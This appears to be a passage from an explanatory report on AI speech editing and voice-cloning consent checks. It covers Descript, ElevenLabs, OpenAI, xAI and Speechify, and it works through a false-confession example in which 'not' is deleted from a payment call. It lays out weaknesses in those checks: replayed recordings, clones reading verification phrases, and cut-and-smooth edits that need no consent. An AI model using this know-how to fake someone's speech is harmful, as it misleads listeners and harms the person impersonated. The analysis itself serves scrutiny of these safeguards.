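Here v₀ is the prediction without the condition, v_c is the prediction with it, and w is the strength. If v₀ is 0.2 and v_c is 0.5, a strength of 1 gives 0.5 and a strength of 3 gives 1.1.

An editor has two conditions, the requested words and the surrounding sound, and it is useful to control them separately. A network that can predict with neither, with the text alone or with both allows this:

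v = v₀ + w_text·(v_text − v₀) + w_audio·(v_both − v_text)

Raising w_text makes the software follow the typed words more closely, and raising w_audio makes the result sound more like the recording around it. When both are 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction, v_both. Descript's editor has separate controls like these, though the company has not said whether it uses this exact formula.

### A half-second word in Descript's editor

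Descript calls its model Audio Regenerate. The company's paper, *Can you hear the edit?*, describes a codec that compresses the recording into latent frames and a flow-matching network that then fills the gap. Latent frames are lists of numbers that the codec can turn back into sound. Unlike VoiceCraft's tokens, these numbers can take any value.

Descript puts the rate at "only a few dozen" frames per second. Luebs, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *PoDAR*, a paper by Descript's researchers, give exact settings for two research codecs. Both work on audio with 44,100 samples a second and use 64 numbers per frame. One makes a frame from every 1,024 samples, or about 43 frames a second, and the other from every 2,048, or about 21.5. The codec in the product may differ, but these rates give an idea of the scale. At the faster one, replacing "second" with a half-second "first" would go like this:

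1. The codec compresses the recording. Half a second of sound is 22,050 samples, which become about 22 frames. (At the slower rate there would be about 11.)
2. The software masks the frames of "second" and puts about 22 frames of noise in their place.
3. The network receives the noise, the new transcript and the clean frames around the gap. Descript says that 5 to 6 seconds of adjacent recording can be enough to reproduce the voice, which is roughly 215 to 260 frames.
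4. The network moves all 22 noisy frames toward speech together. Descript's illustration shows eight steps, during which the surrounding frames stay fixed. With the two-condition formula above, each step would need three predictions, so the network would run 24 times.
5. The codec turns the finished frames into sound.

The network infers the speaker's timbre, accent and delivery from those few seconds, without being given a description of the speaker. It also copies the room tone, the faint background sound of the place where the recording was made. Descript says this includes echo and even music. In the payment call, the line's hiss would continue through the new word "first". Without the hiss, the word would stand out however good the voice was.

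Guidance exaggerates everything that depends on the condition, including volume, so a strongly guided word can come out distorted or at the wrong level. To address this, Luebs and colleagues trained their codecs on pairs of recordings that differed only in volume, by up to 6 decibels either way, and penalized any change in 63 of the 64 numbers. This moved most of the loudness information into the remaining number, which the editor can leave unguided. The separation is imperfect, since vowels are naturally louder than sounds like "f" and the other numbers still partly reveal the volume. Even so, a speech generator using the new frames matched the speaker similarity of one using ordinary frames after about half as much training.

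Audio Regenerate also smooths cuts by regenerating the words on both sides. If someone deletes "not" from "did not approve" in the payment call, both "did" and "approve" may be synthetic in the edited file.

### What research added in 2026

Descript's page has audio samples but no test results, so the best measurements come from research systems. Several of this year's editors combine the two approaches. A language model or something similar chooses semantic tokens, which carry the words and rough rhythm but little of the speaker's voice. A flow-matching decoder then adds the voice and the room's acoustics.

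Ren, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics*, tested how such an editor handles longer gaps. Its word error rate rose from 3.2% for half-second gaps to 4.2% for 2.5-second gaps, while VoiceCraft's rose from 8.5% to 11.2%. Similarity to the speaker's voice, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.865 to 0.811 for the new editor and from 0.790 to 0.639 for VoiceCraft. Longer insertions are still harder for the new editor, but its performance drops only slightly.

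The same team found that VoiceCraft did worst at deletion. Even to delete a word, VoiceCraft regenerates the audio just before and after the cut, and it often failed to stop in time and produced babble. Ren and colleagues trained their model with rewards for output that a speech recognizer transcribed correctly and that a separate speech model rated as likely. Output whose length was off by more than 20% earned no reward. Their model's error rate on simple deletions was 6.9%, compared with 17.0% for VoiceCraft.

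Researchers have also made editors easier to build. In *CosyEdit*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CosyVoice, an existing text-to-speech model, for editing on only 250 hours of speech. They made the before-and-after examples by cutting up real recordings. For an insertion, they removed a piece of a recording and used the shortened version as the original and the full one as the target. Swapping the two made a deletion example. For a substitution, they cut out a passage, split it in half and put each half back into its own copy of the sentence, which gave two versions that differed only at that spot.

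CosyEdit needs no forced alignment when a user makes an edit. It takes the original speech with the old and new transcripts and generates the whole sentence again, copying what should stay the same. Its word error rate on RealEdit was 4.50%, against 5.05% for SSR-Speech. Ten listeners rated the two about equally, at 4.15 and 4.11 out of 5, for how correctly and smoothly they made the edits. Much larger general-purpose speech models did worse, including one with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 million hours of audio, that had a word error rate of 16.86%. CosyEdit learned to edit from 250 hours of speech, but it started from CosyVoice, a speech generator that had already been trained on other speech. The result therefore shows only that a good speech generator can learn to edit with little extra training.

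*AST* (2026) describes a method that needs no training for editing. It runs an existing flow-matching speech model backward on the original recording to recover the noise that would have produced that recording. The software keeps this noise for the unchanged words, puts fresh noise where the new word should go, and runs the model forward. The unchanged words come out much as they were, with the new word generated between them.

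Running the model backward is only approximate, and the errors are worst near the edit. AST therefore pulls the unchanged words back toward the original. If d measures how far a frame has strayed, the strength of the pull is

γ = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−d))

The strength of the correction, γ, is zero for a frame that has not strayed and approaches 0.8 for one that is badly wrong. A value of 1 would override the model completely. For the new word, γ is always zero. AST's developers tested it on 5,559 edits of audiobook recordings, a set they compiled because they could not get RealEdit for copyright reasons. On the cleaner recordings, AST had a word error rate of 3.59%, against 5.08% for SSR-Speech. Without the correction, AST's rate was 5.63%, worse than SSR-Speech's, so its advantage depends entirely on the correction.

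Length remains a nuisance for flow matching, because the software must decide how many frames to fill before it generates any. F5-TTS estimates the length from the number of letters, which is crude. Deng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *EditVoice*, let the length change during generation. Their model starts with 50 random tokens in the gap and repeatedly inserts, deletes and replaces tokens until they form the word. It gives each possible change a rate λ, and the chance that the change happens during a step of length h is

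p = 1 − e^(−hλ)

For example, a rate of 10 and a step of 0.05 give a chance of about 39%. The model can also correct its own mistakes, because it can change tokens it has already placed. In a test of generating whole sentences, eight extra correction steps cut the word error rate from 2.66% to 1.55%.

EditVoice can use forced alignment to find the gap, or it can start from the entire recording and infer what to change. The table compares both versions with the other two systems.

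| System | Training for editing | Test | Word error rate | SSR-Speech in the same test | Unedited recordings in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyEdit | 250 hours, added to an existing model | RealEdit | 4.50% | 5.05% | 6.06% |
| AST | None, uses an existing model | Audiobooks, cleaner set | 3.59% | 5.08% | Not reported |
| EditVoice, with alignment | 10,000 hours, for speech generation and editing together | RealEdit | 4.40% | 4.75% | 5.59% |
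| EditVoice, without alignment | The same model | RealEdit | 4.67% | 4.75% | 5.59% |

These rates are comparable only within a row because the teams used different speech recognizers. Deng and colleagues, for example, also tested CosyEdit and got 3.94%. In both RealEdit tests, the edited speech scored better than the real recordings, though it can't have been more faithful to the speaker. Recognizers make fewer errors on clear, regular speech. Peng and colleagues noticed this in 2024 with an older editor, FluentSpeech, which had a lower word error rate than the original recordings even though listeners found it harder to understand. A low error rate therefore shows that the software produced the requested words, but is weak evidence that they sound natural in context.

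The systems also differ in how much of the original recording they keep. EditVoice copied 76.7% of the original frames into the edited version with alignment and 31.5% without it. CosyEdit normally regenerates the entire sentence. Changing one word can therefore leave most of the file synthetic.

### Why editors no longer need enrollment

Enrollment is the step in which a voice owner supplies speech so that a tool can create a clone. Older editors needed something similar. VoCo could use only sounds that were already recorded, and its developers wanted 20 to 40 minutes of speech. EditSpeech took each voice from a table with one entry per training speaker. Of the English versions that Tan and colleagues trained, the one with the most speakers covered 109 people and used 99% of each person's recordings for training. To add anyone else, the developers would have had to gather recordings of that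 person and retrain the model.

A zero-shot editor copies the voice from the recording that the user wants to change. Anyone who has that recording has everything the software needs, and the speaker doesn't have to take part or even know. Descript says its Audio Regenerate feature uses "no per-speaker models and no lengthy enrollment prompts".

Swapping "second" for "first" doesn't require more speech, but harder cases might benefit from it. Ren and colleagues' similarity scores fall as the gap grows, so a longer sample could plausibly improve a long insertion. More speech might also help when a recording is very noisy, since it may not contain five usable seconds.

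A company that still asks for enrollment therefore does so by choice, since the editor would work just as well without it. The company can use the step to check that the voice owner agrees. Descript says that it builds the feature around consent and intends it for repairing the user's own recordings.

The trained models for VoiceCraft, SSR-Speech and F5-TTS are publicly available, so no company controls how people use them. Anyone who runs one on their own computer can skip enrollment. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that a few seconds of audio could be enough for impersonation and fraud, but argued that an open release would help other researchers develop countermeasures.

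## How do voice cloning tools check that the speaker has agreed?

Most companies that sell voice cloning ask for some sign that the voice owner agrees before they make a clone, such as a ticked box, a sentence read aloud or a signed contract. These are all indirect evidence, because software can't observe agreement itself.

| Check, from weakest to strongest | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
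|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The user claims to have permission | Whether the voice owner knows about the clone |
| Set statement read aloud | A recording of the right words exists | When and why someone made it, and whether it is genuine |
| Live recording | The sound arrived through a microphone during enrollment | Whether it came from a person or a loudspeaker |
| Fresh phrase with a voice match | The words are new and the voice resembles the sample | Whether a voice clone spoke them |
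| Signed contract that staff review | Which uses the signer accepted | Whether the recordings are of the signer, unless staff check that too |

None of these checks proves that the speaker agreed willingly. An employee whose manager wants a clone of their voice may read out any phrase they are given, and so may someone who thinks they are testing a microphone. A contract comes closest to proof, because the signer can see the terms, take advice and refuse.

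### A ticked box

Self-attestation means the user declares that they have the right to clone a voice. ElevenLabs relies on it for the faster of its two types of clone. According to ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning*, the user uploads or records some speech, names the voice, confirms that they have the right and the consent to clone it, and saves it. The samples need to total only 10 seconds. Someone with only the recording of the payment call could do all this without the speaker finding out.

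The user would have to lie about having the speaker's agreement, and ElevenLabs says it can trace any audio from its models back to the person who generated it. This may deter some people, but tracing helps only after the audio has been generated and somebody complains.

ElevenLabs' own accounts conflict on whether users must verify their voice to make an instant clone. *Voice cloning* says that both instant and professional clones include a "voice-captcha" step, in which users have to show that they are providing the voice themselves. The company's guide to instant cloning has no such step. Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, a comparison on the company's site, lists only "consent confirmation" for instant clones and mentions voice verification only for professional ones. The guide is probably right, since it takes users through the actual screens.

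Speechify, a text-to-speech company, also used to rely on its customers' word that the speaker had agreed. A customer's software only had to send the speaker's full name and email address with the sample. *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that Speechify replaced this with a spoken check in a version dated September 13, 2026, and switched off the old method ten days later. Speechify normally gives customers 12 months to adapt to such a change, but it allowed less time because it considers cloning without a check "a safety liability". Clones made under the old method still work.

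### A set statement

A consent statement is a set text that the voice owner reads aloud to authorize the clone. OpenAI clones recorded voices only for eligible customers, and it publishes a one-sentence statement in each of 16 languages. In English, the speaker says they are "the owner of this voice" and lets OpenAI use it to "create a synthetic voice model". The check fails if the speaker departs from the text. The customer uploads this recording and a separate sample of up to 60 seconds, and the two voices must match. *Chirp 3*, Google Cloud's guide to its cloning service, gives the same English sentence with Google's name in place of OpenAI's.

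In the OpenAI and Google consent sentences, the speaker gives permission to OpenAI or Google. Neither sentence mentions the customer, the business that pays for the service and will decide what the clone says, and the speaker may know nothing about that business. OpenAI also lets a customer reuse one consent recording for several clones of the same person.

Microsoft has speakers record a statement giving their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, which makes a statement recorded for one company harder to reuse at another. Microsoft treats this statement as explicit consent, but the speaker says "I am aware that recordings of my voice will be used" to make a synthetic version, and people can be aware of something they object to.

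A set text is easy to check, because speech recognition software only has to compare the recording with a known sentence. It is also easy to prepare for, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all publish their wording, and OpenAI and Microsoft let customers upload a file recorded earlier. Google's statement differs from OpenAI's by a single word, and transcript-driven editing makes that change easy.

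### How Descript's enrollment shrank

Descript has used spoken consent since Overdub, its original voice-cloning feature, but the recording is now much shorter. At first, Descript asked the voice owner to read a consent statement and then a training script for at least 10 minutes, preferably 30. The clone was ready in two to 24 hours. In the statement, the speaker claimed to own the voice, agreed to the clone, and acknowledged that the owner of the Descript account "and anyone with whom the owner shares access" would be able to generate speech in that voice.

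The long script was there to train the model, but it also worked as a safeguard. Speakers had to read aloud for 10 minutes, so they knew they were being recorded, and a person who had only a recording of someone else's phone call could not supply a reading of the script.

Descript then let users skip it. *Overdub* (Diao, 2025) describes an option to read a brief "Voice ID" statement and upload existing audio, ideally from the podcast in which the user wanted to use the clone. (The page has a 2025 date and a headline about 2026, so it doesn't show when Descript introduced the option.) The option saved users up to half an hour, but it made the consent statement and the voice sample separate recordings. The statement therefore shows that the sampled speaker agreed only if both recordings are of the same person.

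The current design removes that problem by using the consent statement as the voice sample. According to Descript's *Create a custom voice clone*, the voice owner reads 63 words, which takes about half a minute. In the first sentence, the owner asks Descript for "an artificial version of my voice that I can use". The rest is a short description of the Earth, which gives the model more speech to copy. Users can't add other samples later, so Descript always clones the voice that gave consent and has no second recording to compare with it.

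The new statement is less informative about who may use the clone. Its phrase "I can use" is accurate for a podcaster who clones their own voice. But Descript also lets a user clone someone else's voice by uploading a recording of that person reading the statement. The user then controls the clone, though the speaker has mentioned only their own use of it. Under the old wording, the speaker acknowledged that the account's owner and others could generate speech in their voice. Descript dropped that warning, which people who send their voice to a collaborator need most.

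Descript says it cannot make a clone of:

- someone who has died
- someone who does not consent
- someone who is unable to record the consent statement
- audio from an AI or another artificial source.

Descript calls any attempt to get around the process a breach of its terms. The first and third refusals follow from the design, since neither person can read the statement. The other two are harder to enforce. Descript's guide doesn't explain how the company would recognize a synthetic voice in an uploaded file. If the company failed to recognize one, a synthetic statement could be accepted as the consent of a person who never agreed. Descript's ethics statement describes the spoken check as "ensuring" that customers can clone only voices whose owners have authorized it, which is too strong a claim for a process that accepts uploads.

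### Live recordings and fresh phrases

A tool can refuse uploads and record the speaker directly through a microphone. Microsoft has made this the responsibility of customers whose apps clone their users' voices. Its *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*, in a 2024 version, required these customers to block existing recordings, have users record their samples inside the app, and let users withdraw their voices at any time. Microsoft's own system accepts uploaded consent statements, so the live check depends on each customer's software.

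Requiring a live recording prevents the simplest trick, uploading an old file. It doesn't prove that a person is speaking, because someone can play a recording through a loudspeaker held to the microphone or use software that feeds a file to the browser as if it were microphone input. If the text to be read aloud never changes, that recording could be months old.

Changing the text for every enrollment makes it much harder to prepare a recording in advance. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, proposed this kind of check in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). For each session, a language model writes two new sentences. In the first, the speaker gives consent and names the cloning model. The second is about an everyday subject, such as the weather or coffee, and includes a range of vowels and consonants. The speaker reads both into a microphone, and a speech recognizer transcribes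 them. If the transcript matches the text, the cloning model unlocks and uses the same recording as its voice sample.

Nobody could cut such a sentence out of the payment call, because the speaker never mentioned a cloning model or the smell of coffee. Like Descript's statement, the sentence also guarantees that the voice heard giving consent is the one that gets cloned. Hugging Face suggests that developers could adapt the code to clone a voice from other recordings that the speaker agrees to. That would remove the guarantee unless the tool also compared the voices, a check that Hugging Face mentions only as a possible later addition.

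Hugging Face concedes that a person could generate the new sentence with a different speech synthesizer. A person can also skip the check by running the cloning model directly, as with the open editing models. Several of the example sentences name Chatterbox, a model anyone can download.

Speechify's new check uses a phrase that works once, expires soon and is valid only for the customer who requested it. The customer's software shows the phrase to the speaker, records them reading it and sends the recording to Speechify with the voice sample to be cloned. Speechify transcribes the recording to check the words against the phrase, then compares the voice with the sample. It reports a misread phrase and a mismatched voice as separate errors, and keeps the recording as evidence. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* adds that "permission relayed by someone else does not pass", so an actor, for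 example, has to read the phrase and can't have a manager vouch for them instead.

ElevenLabs checks its professional clones in a similar way. According to an older ElevenLabs description, users had 10 seconds to read a short text aloud, and the system compared that voice with their uploads. After five failures, they had to ask the company to verify them by hand. In *Professional Voice Cloning*, ElevenLabs now tells users to wait 24 hours or contact support if they fail.

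ElevenLabs lets people make professional clones only of themselves, even if someone else has given them permission. Anyone who wants to lend their voice has to create the clone in their own account, where it stays, and share it through a private link. This rule is stricter than Descript's. ElevenLabs acknowledges that its voice check can't guarantee that a recording belongs to the person who submits it, only that this person was "present and actively participating".

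### xAI's two steps

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched a cloning service in spring 2026. xAI's *Custom Voices* describes two steps. The speaker first reads a verification phrase, which a speech recognizer transcribes and matches in real time. The software then computes speaker embeddings from the phrase and from the full recording, to confirm that both come from one person. (A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes how a voice sounds.)

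xAI says the first step confirms "intent and presence". It may well confirm presence, but intent is doubtful. The phrase in the company's announcement is "My voice is my key", and xAI's *Clone your voice from 2 minutes of audio* shows six unrelated words: lantern, river, copper, meadow, harbor and pine. Nobody who reads these aloud has agreed to anything. A trickster could pass them off as a sound check, which would be harder with Hugging Face's sentence because the speaker has to say "I give my consent".

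xAI also claims that users can't clone a voice from an existing recording, or clone anyone's voice but their own. Other parts of its site are hard to reconcile with that. The product page invites users to upload a short recording. The xAI documentation for business customers describes a way for their software to create clones directly, in which an audio file of up to two minutes is the only thing they must supply. It doesn't mention a passphrase. These customers need an Enterprise contract, so xAI may check their consent arrangements in some other way, but the documentation describes none.

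In its report on the launch, Social Media Today said the process was not foolproof. It also asked what happens to an employee's cloned voice after they leave the business, which a passphrase cannot settle.

### How software compares two voices

When the consent recording and the sample are separate, the tool must check whether they come from the same person. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. Developers train the network to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person, whatever the words, and different ones for different people. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for text to speech* calls these embeddings voice signatures. Microsoft may compute one from the consent statement and others from randomly chosen training audio, to confirm that they match "with reasonable confidence".

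A common way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.

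Real embeddings typically contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the consent statement's embedding is (3, 4, 0) and the sample's is (4, 3, 0). Both have a length of 5, so their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96. A sample from someone else might give (0, 3, 4), which also has a length of 5, and the similarity would be 12/25, or 0.48. A tool that requires at least 0.70 would accept the first sample and reject the second.

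Real scores are seldom so far apart. A cold, a cheap microphone or an echoing room lowers a real owner's score, and some strangers sound alike. Any threshold the company sets will turn away some real owners (false rejections) and let some impostors through (false acceptances). The cloning companies' guides give no thresholds or error rates, so the figures in this table are invented. They assume 1,000 attempts by real owners and 1,000 by impostors who read the phrase in their own voice but submit a sample of someone else's voice.

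| Similarity needed to pass | Owners wrongly rejected | Impostors wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 stops 17 more of every 1,000 impostors and rejects 110 more of every 1,000 owners. Impostors are probably much rarer than owners. If 10 in every 10,000 applicants were impostors, the stricter setting would reject about 1,100 more owners and stop an average of 0.17 more impostors. That is roughly 6,500 rejected owners for each additional impostor stopped, which gives a company a commercial reason to be lenient. But a rejected owner can usually try again, while an impostor's victim may never learn that the clone exists.

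A strict threshold with retries can reject fewer owners and admit fewer impostors than a looser threshold with a single attempt. Suppose the tool requires 0.80 and allows five attempts, as ElevenLabs once did. If the attempts were independent, an owner would fail all five with a probability of 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. An impostor would get through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5%. With a single attempt at 0.70, 4% of owners fail and 2% of impostors pass.

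But attempts aren't independent, because an owner who recorded the samples in a studio and takes the test on a laptop may fail every time for the same reason. ElevenLabs advises users to take the test with similar equipment and in a similar tone of voice, without background noise, and to read each line only once. BeyondWords, another text-to-speech company, warns that verification may fail if the consent recording is unclear or doesn't closely match the samples. This advice suggests that false rejections are a familiar problem.

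Resemble AI's chief executive testified to the US Senate that the company blocked any user whose consent clip did not match the other clips (Ahmed, 2024). According to *Our Commitment to Consent* (Ahmed, 2024), the matching was done by Resemblyzer, a program that the company has released for anyone to use. In August 2026, Ahmed announced that the company was no longer selling voice generation to new customers, though it would support existing ones (*Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection*, 2026). Resemble AI now describes its consent and speaker checks for cloning in the past tense. Its voice models, including Chatterbox, are still free to download, although the company no longer has its main reason to check who uses them.

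A voice match is also much better at stopping ordinary impostors than at stopping voice clones. The impostors in the table use their own voices. A more capable impostor would use another tool to clone the victim's voice from an old recording, then have the clone read the phrase. If the companies' programs score clones as highly as those in the Bengaluru hospital study did, a threshold strict enough to reject clones would also reject many real owners.

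### Signed contracts

A written contract can cover terms that a spoken consent statement leaves out. Respeecher, which clones voices for films and other productions, says it won't start work without a signed agreement for the specific project. Respeecher's *AI Voice Consent* (2026) lists what such an agreement should contain. The agreement should name the project, platform, territory and language, say how much audio the producer may generate and for how long, and set the pay. It should exclude uses that the actor objects to, such as political advertisements, and say whether the actor can withdraw consent and what happens to finished audio if they do. A separate clause should cover whether anyone may use the voice to train other models.

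Of these checks, only a contract defines what the permission covers. For example, it could let a company use an executive's cloned voice for training videos but not for statements about payments, and the permission could end when the executive leaves. Respeecher also recommends letting the actor or a representative hear the generated lines before final approval. Unlike the other designs, which check for consent to being cloned, this review checks for consent to particular words.

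The article also advertises Respeecher's services, so it is weak evidence of how carefully the company reviews contracts. A signature doesn't show that the recordings are of the person who signed. Staff have to confirm that separately or combine the contract with a spoken check. BeyondWords requires a spoken statement and lets users add contracts or other written consent in support. For an earlier custom voice service, Google Cloud reviewed each intended use and whether the voice actor had given adequate consent, and required a recording of a sentence that Google chose.

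That combination tests more than any single check, but it is slow and expensive. A film studio already negotiates with its actors, so one more document adds little work. A podcaster who wants to fix a wrong date the night before an episode comes out probably won't wait for a review.

### People who cannot read a phrase aloud

Spoken checks exclude some of the people with the best reasons to want a clone. Someone who has lost their speech to illness or surgery can't read a statement aloud, and Descript's rules bar them from making a clone. People whose speech has changed may read the phrase and still fail the voice match. The slurred voice of the writer with motor neurone disease, for example, could easily have been too different from the old one to pass.

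xAI advertises its service for people who have lost the ability to speak, yet it requires a spoken phrase and says it doesn't clone existing recordings. Taken together, these rules would help only people who enrolled while they could still talk. ElevenLabs likewise suggests professional clones for people who are losing their voices. They need to act early, because the model works best with two to three hours of speech and the verification test comes after the recording.

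Descript requires the consent statement to be read in English, even if the clone will speak another language, so voice owners may have to read out a statement they don't fully understand. Microsoft instead requires the statement to be in the same language as the training recordings.

People who can't complete a spoken check can still use tools that only require ticking a box, but forgers can use those tools too. A signed agreement works better for someone who can no longer speak but can still write or type, if staff also confirm that the old recordings are of that person. Respeecher also accepts written consent from a family or foundation to use a dead person's voice, and has worked on this basis with the voices of the rapper Riky Rick and the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain.

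## Which edits does a speaker's consent unlock, and which need none?

In Descript, a user needs a speaker's recorded consent to generate new words in that speaker's voice by typing them, but not to delete words, move them or smooth the joins. The consent check therefore doesn't stop someone who has never contacted the speaker from taking "not" out of a sentence and hiding the cut.

### Descript's rules for each kind of edit

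Descript uses one feature, Regenerate, for both insertion and smoothing. Descript's *Release Version 103*, which announced that Overdub would become part of Regenerate, says permission depends on whether the user changes the text. If the user highlights a passage without changing the words, the software speaks them again in a voice that sounds like the speaker's. If the user edits the words, Descript requires the speaker's authorization. In practice, Descript says, the speaker must have a "custom AI speaker", its name for a voice clone, and the user must assign it to that person's part of the transcript.

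| Edit | Permission that Descript asks for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Delete words | None | None listed |
| Move or copy recorded words | None | None listed |
| Smooth a join, or regenerate the same words | None | English only |
| Replace or insert words | A clone that the speaker has authorized | English only, 250 characters at a time |
| Change the mouth in a video to match smoothed audio | A ticked box | English only, 250 characters at a time, one speaker facing the camera |
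| Change the mouth in a video to match new words | A ticked box and an authorized clone | The same |
| Replace the recorded voice with a stock voice | None | Single tracks only |

The 250-character limit allows about 45 words, or a little under 20 seconds of speech at an ordinary pace. "I did not approve the second payment, but I knew about it" has 57 characters, so it would fit four times. The limit applies to each use of the feature, not to the whole recording, so a user can start again at the next passage. This makes a long speech tedious to type out but doesn't prevent a short false confession.

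The last row of the table covers a separate feature, described in Descript's *Convert to AI speech*, that replaces recorded speech with one of the company's built-in voices and leaves the original video in place. A built-in voice doesn't sound like the person on screen, so it would fool only viewers who don't know how that person talks.

### Removing "not"

If someone had the recording of the payment call and nothing else from the speaker, Descript would refuse to change "second" to "first" without a voice clone the speaker had authorized.

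An editor can delete "not" from "I did not approve the second payment" without the speaker's consent, leaving "I did approve the second payment". Descript's *Release round up* (August 2026) says that users who delete words to make a cut can now choose to regenerate the video, the audio or both at the join. In this case, the software can regenerate "did" and "approve", the words on either side of the cut. Descript's *Use Regenerate to fix or smooth out any jumpy, abrupt, or awkward audio* says that this uses "the original voice" and that a clone is needed only if the words change. The user can listen to the result, then keep it, try another variation or go back to the original.

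A user can delete a "not" without the speaker's consent but needs consent to type one in. If the speaker says "not" elsewhere in the call, the user can get around this restriction by copying the word, pasting it where they want it and smoothing the joins. Descript's help pages don't mention any permission for copying recorded words.

Descript has a reasonable case for drawing the line here. People deleted words from tape with razor blades, and any audio editor can do it now, so a Descript user who couldn't delete "not" would open another program. But Descript also smooths the edit, which involves imitating the speaker. Descript's *Ethics Statement* says that "you should own and control the use of your digital voice". Speakers don't have much control over their digital voice when a stranger can have a neural network regenerate their "did" and "approve". Descript could fairly reply that smoothing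 creates no reusable clone and adds no words.

Regenerating unchanged words can also alter what they imply. Descript recommends it for changing "the tone or delivery" of a passage. In the payment sentence, stress on "second" may lead listeners to conclude that the speaker approved the first payment, while stress on "I" may suggest that somebody else approved the second. Descript's instructions don't describe a way to choose which word is stressed, but users can keep generating variations until the stress falls where they want it. This doesn't require the speaker's consent, because the text hasn't changed.

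### What changes with video

A cut in a filmed interview usually makes the speaker's head jump, so viewers can tell that something is missing. Descript now offers a tool to hide these jumps. Its *Smooth jump cuts* says the tool scans an edited video for the jumps left by deleted words and regenerates the picture and sound at each one. Bendel (2026) explains in *Jumpcut Smoothing* that the software generates new frames to bridge the gap, using the surrounding footage for the person's face, the lighting and the background. It then adjusts the lips to match the audio. According to Descript's *Changelog*, a later update added a "Smooth all" button that treats every cut in a project at once.

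Descript's *Regenerate video (beta) to match your updated audio* requires the user to tick a box for changes to a speaker's face. The user must agree to Descript's use of "your visual performance" and acknowledge that the process uses data that may count as biometric. The wording suits people editing videos of themselves. If a producer is editing a guest, the producer ticks the box and the guest may never see it. This self-attestation covers the use of the face, not the words it appears to say.

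Smoothing a video requires the box but not a voice clone. If the payment call had been filmed, an editor could delete "not", repair the sound, smooth the jump in the picture and match the lip movements to the edited audio without involving the speaker.

### Software that chooses what to delete

Descript also has tools that pick the words to remove. One finds filler words, and Descript's list of them includes "um" and "uh" but also "I guess", "I suppose", "kind of" and "sort of". These phrases are often padding, but deleting one can change the meaning of a sentence. "I guess I approved the second payment" is a much weaker admission than "I approved the second payment". The user can review each filler word before deleting it, but Descript doesn't ask the speaker to approve the deletion.

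Another tool trims whole passages. The user sets a slider to low, medium or heavy, and the software removes passages it classifies as repetitive or off topic. Descript's *Edit for Clarity* says that the optional "Reword for flow" setting also generates new speech and requires a clone of each speaker's voice. So, as with manual edits, the software can cut an answer heavily without the speaker's consent but needs that consent to add a connecting phrase.

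Inside the project, this tool crosses out the words it has removed and shows generated ones in blue, so an editor can check both against the original. A listener who receives only the exported audio can't see these marks.

Underlord, Descript's editing agent, takes instructions in plain language. Descript says it can run tools such as filler-word removal and Edit for Clarity. Descript's guides to Underlord don't set out separate consent rules for it, which is a surprising omission for a feature meant to handle "nearly any editing goal". Since Underlord works through the same tools as a user, it presumably needs an authorized clone wherever a user would and can delete a word such as "not" as freely as a user can.

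Descript suggests that a user who dislikes a sentence ask Underlord for alternatives, pick one and use Regenerate to swap it in. A person still chooses the words, but may not be the person whose voice speaks them. Underlord can also work with nobody at the editor, because Descript accepts instructions from other companies' software for filler-word removal and "anything else Underlord can do". Someone could set this up to clean every new recording automatically, and Underlord might then remove the speaker's "I guess" before anyone read the transcript.

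Descript lets users undo Underlord's changes or return to an earlier version of the project. A careful editor can use these features to recover from a mistake, but they don't help a guest who has no access to the project and doesn't know that anything changed.

### One consent, three questions

A consent statement has to cover whether anyone may clone the voice, who may use the clone, and whether the speaker approves of what it says, though people who read the statement may think they are answering a single question.

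**May anyone clone this voice?** Descript handles this best. Besides requiring a recorded consent statement, it has a check when the clone is in use. Descript's *Privacy Policy* (2025) says that it makes voiceprints (similar to speaker embeddings) from both the consent statement and the recording that the user is editing, "to authenticate you and prevent fraud". Comparing the two could stop a user from unlocking a stranger's recording with a clone of the user's own voice. The policy doesn't say how different the voiceprints have to be to count as a mismatch, or what happens if they are.

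**Who may use the clone?** The speaker's control depends on whose account holds the clone. Descript's *Manage your AI Speakers* explains that each clone is saved to a drive, a workspace that a team can share. The creator can use the clone on any drive they can access and share it with other members. The available actions are sharing, renaming and deleting. No setting limits a colleague to one project, subject or month, so a guest cannot authorize a producer to fix a mispronounced name and nothing else.

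Descript's *Terms of Service* (2025) limit access to a voice clone to "you, and people you explicitly share access with", apart from some uses by Descript itself. Its employees and contractors may listen to samples to check quality and look for misuse, and may have the clone say "a series of non-defamatory utterances" for internal testing. The speaker accepts all of this by reading a short consent statement aloud, though the statement mentions none of it.

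In an earlier ethics statement, quoted by Digital Trends, Descript promised that people could clone only their own voices and that each user had "sole authority to decide when and how it is used". The current statement omits both promises, which would no longer hold because Descript now lets a producer upload a guest's consent statement and control the clone.

The same arrangement makes consent hard to withdraw. Descript tells customers that they can limit access to a clone or delete it permanently. But a guest whose producer created the clone may not have a Descript account. The help pages describe no control that guest can use, and the terms have no clause on withdrawing consent to a clone. The guest can ask the producer or the company to delete it. Descript tells people in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland that they can revoke consent at any time when the company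 relies on it to process their data, and that they can request erasure, subject to some limits. Even a successful request won't remove copies of an episode that people have already downloaded.

Descript doesn't ask speakers to approve the particular words in an edit, and neither its terms nor its help pages describe such a step. Speakers give the consent statement before the edit, sometimes months before, when they can't know what a user will type.

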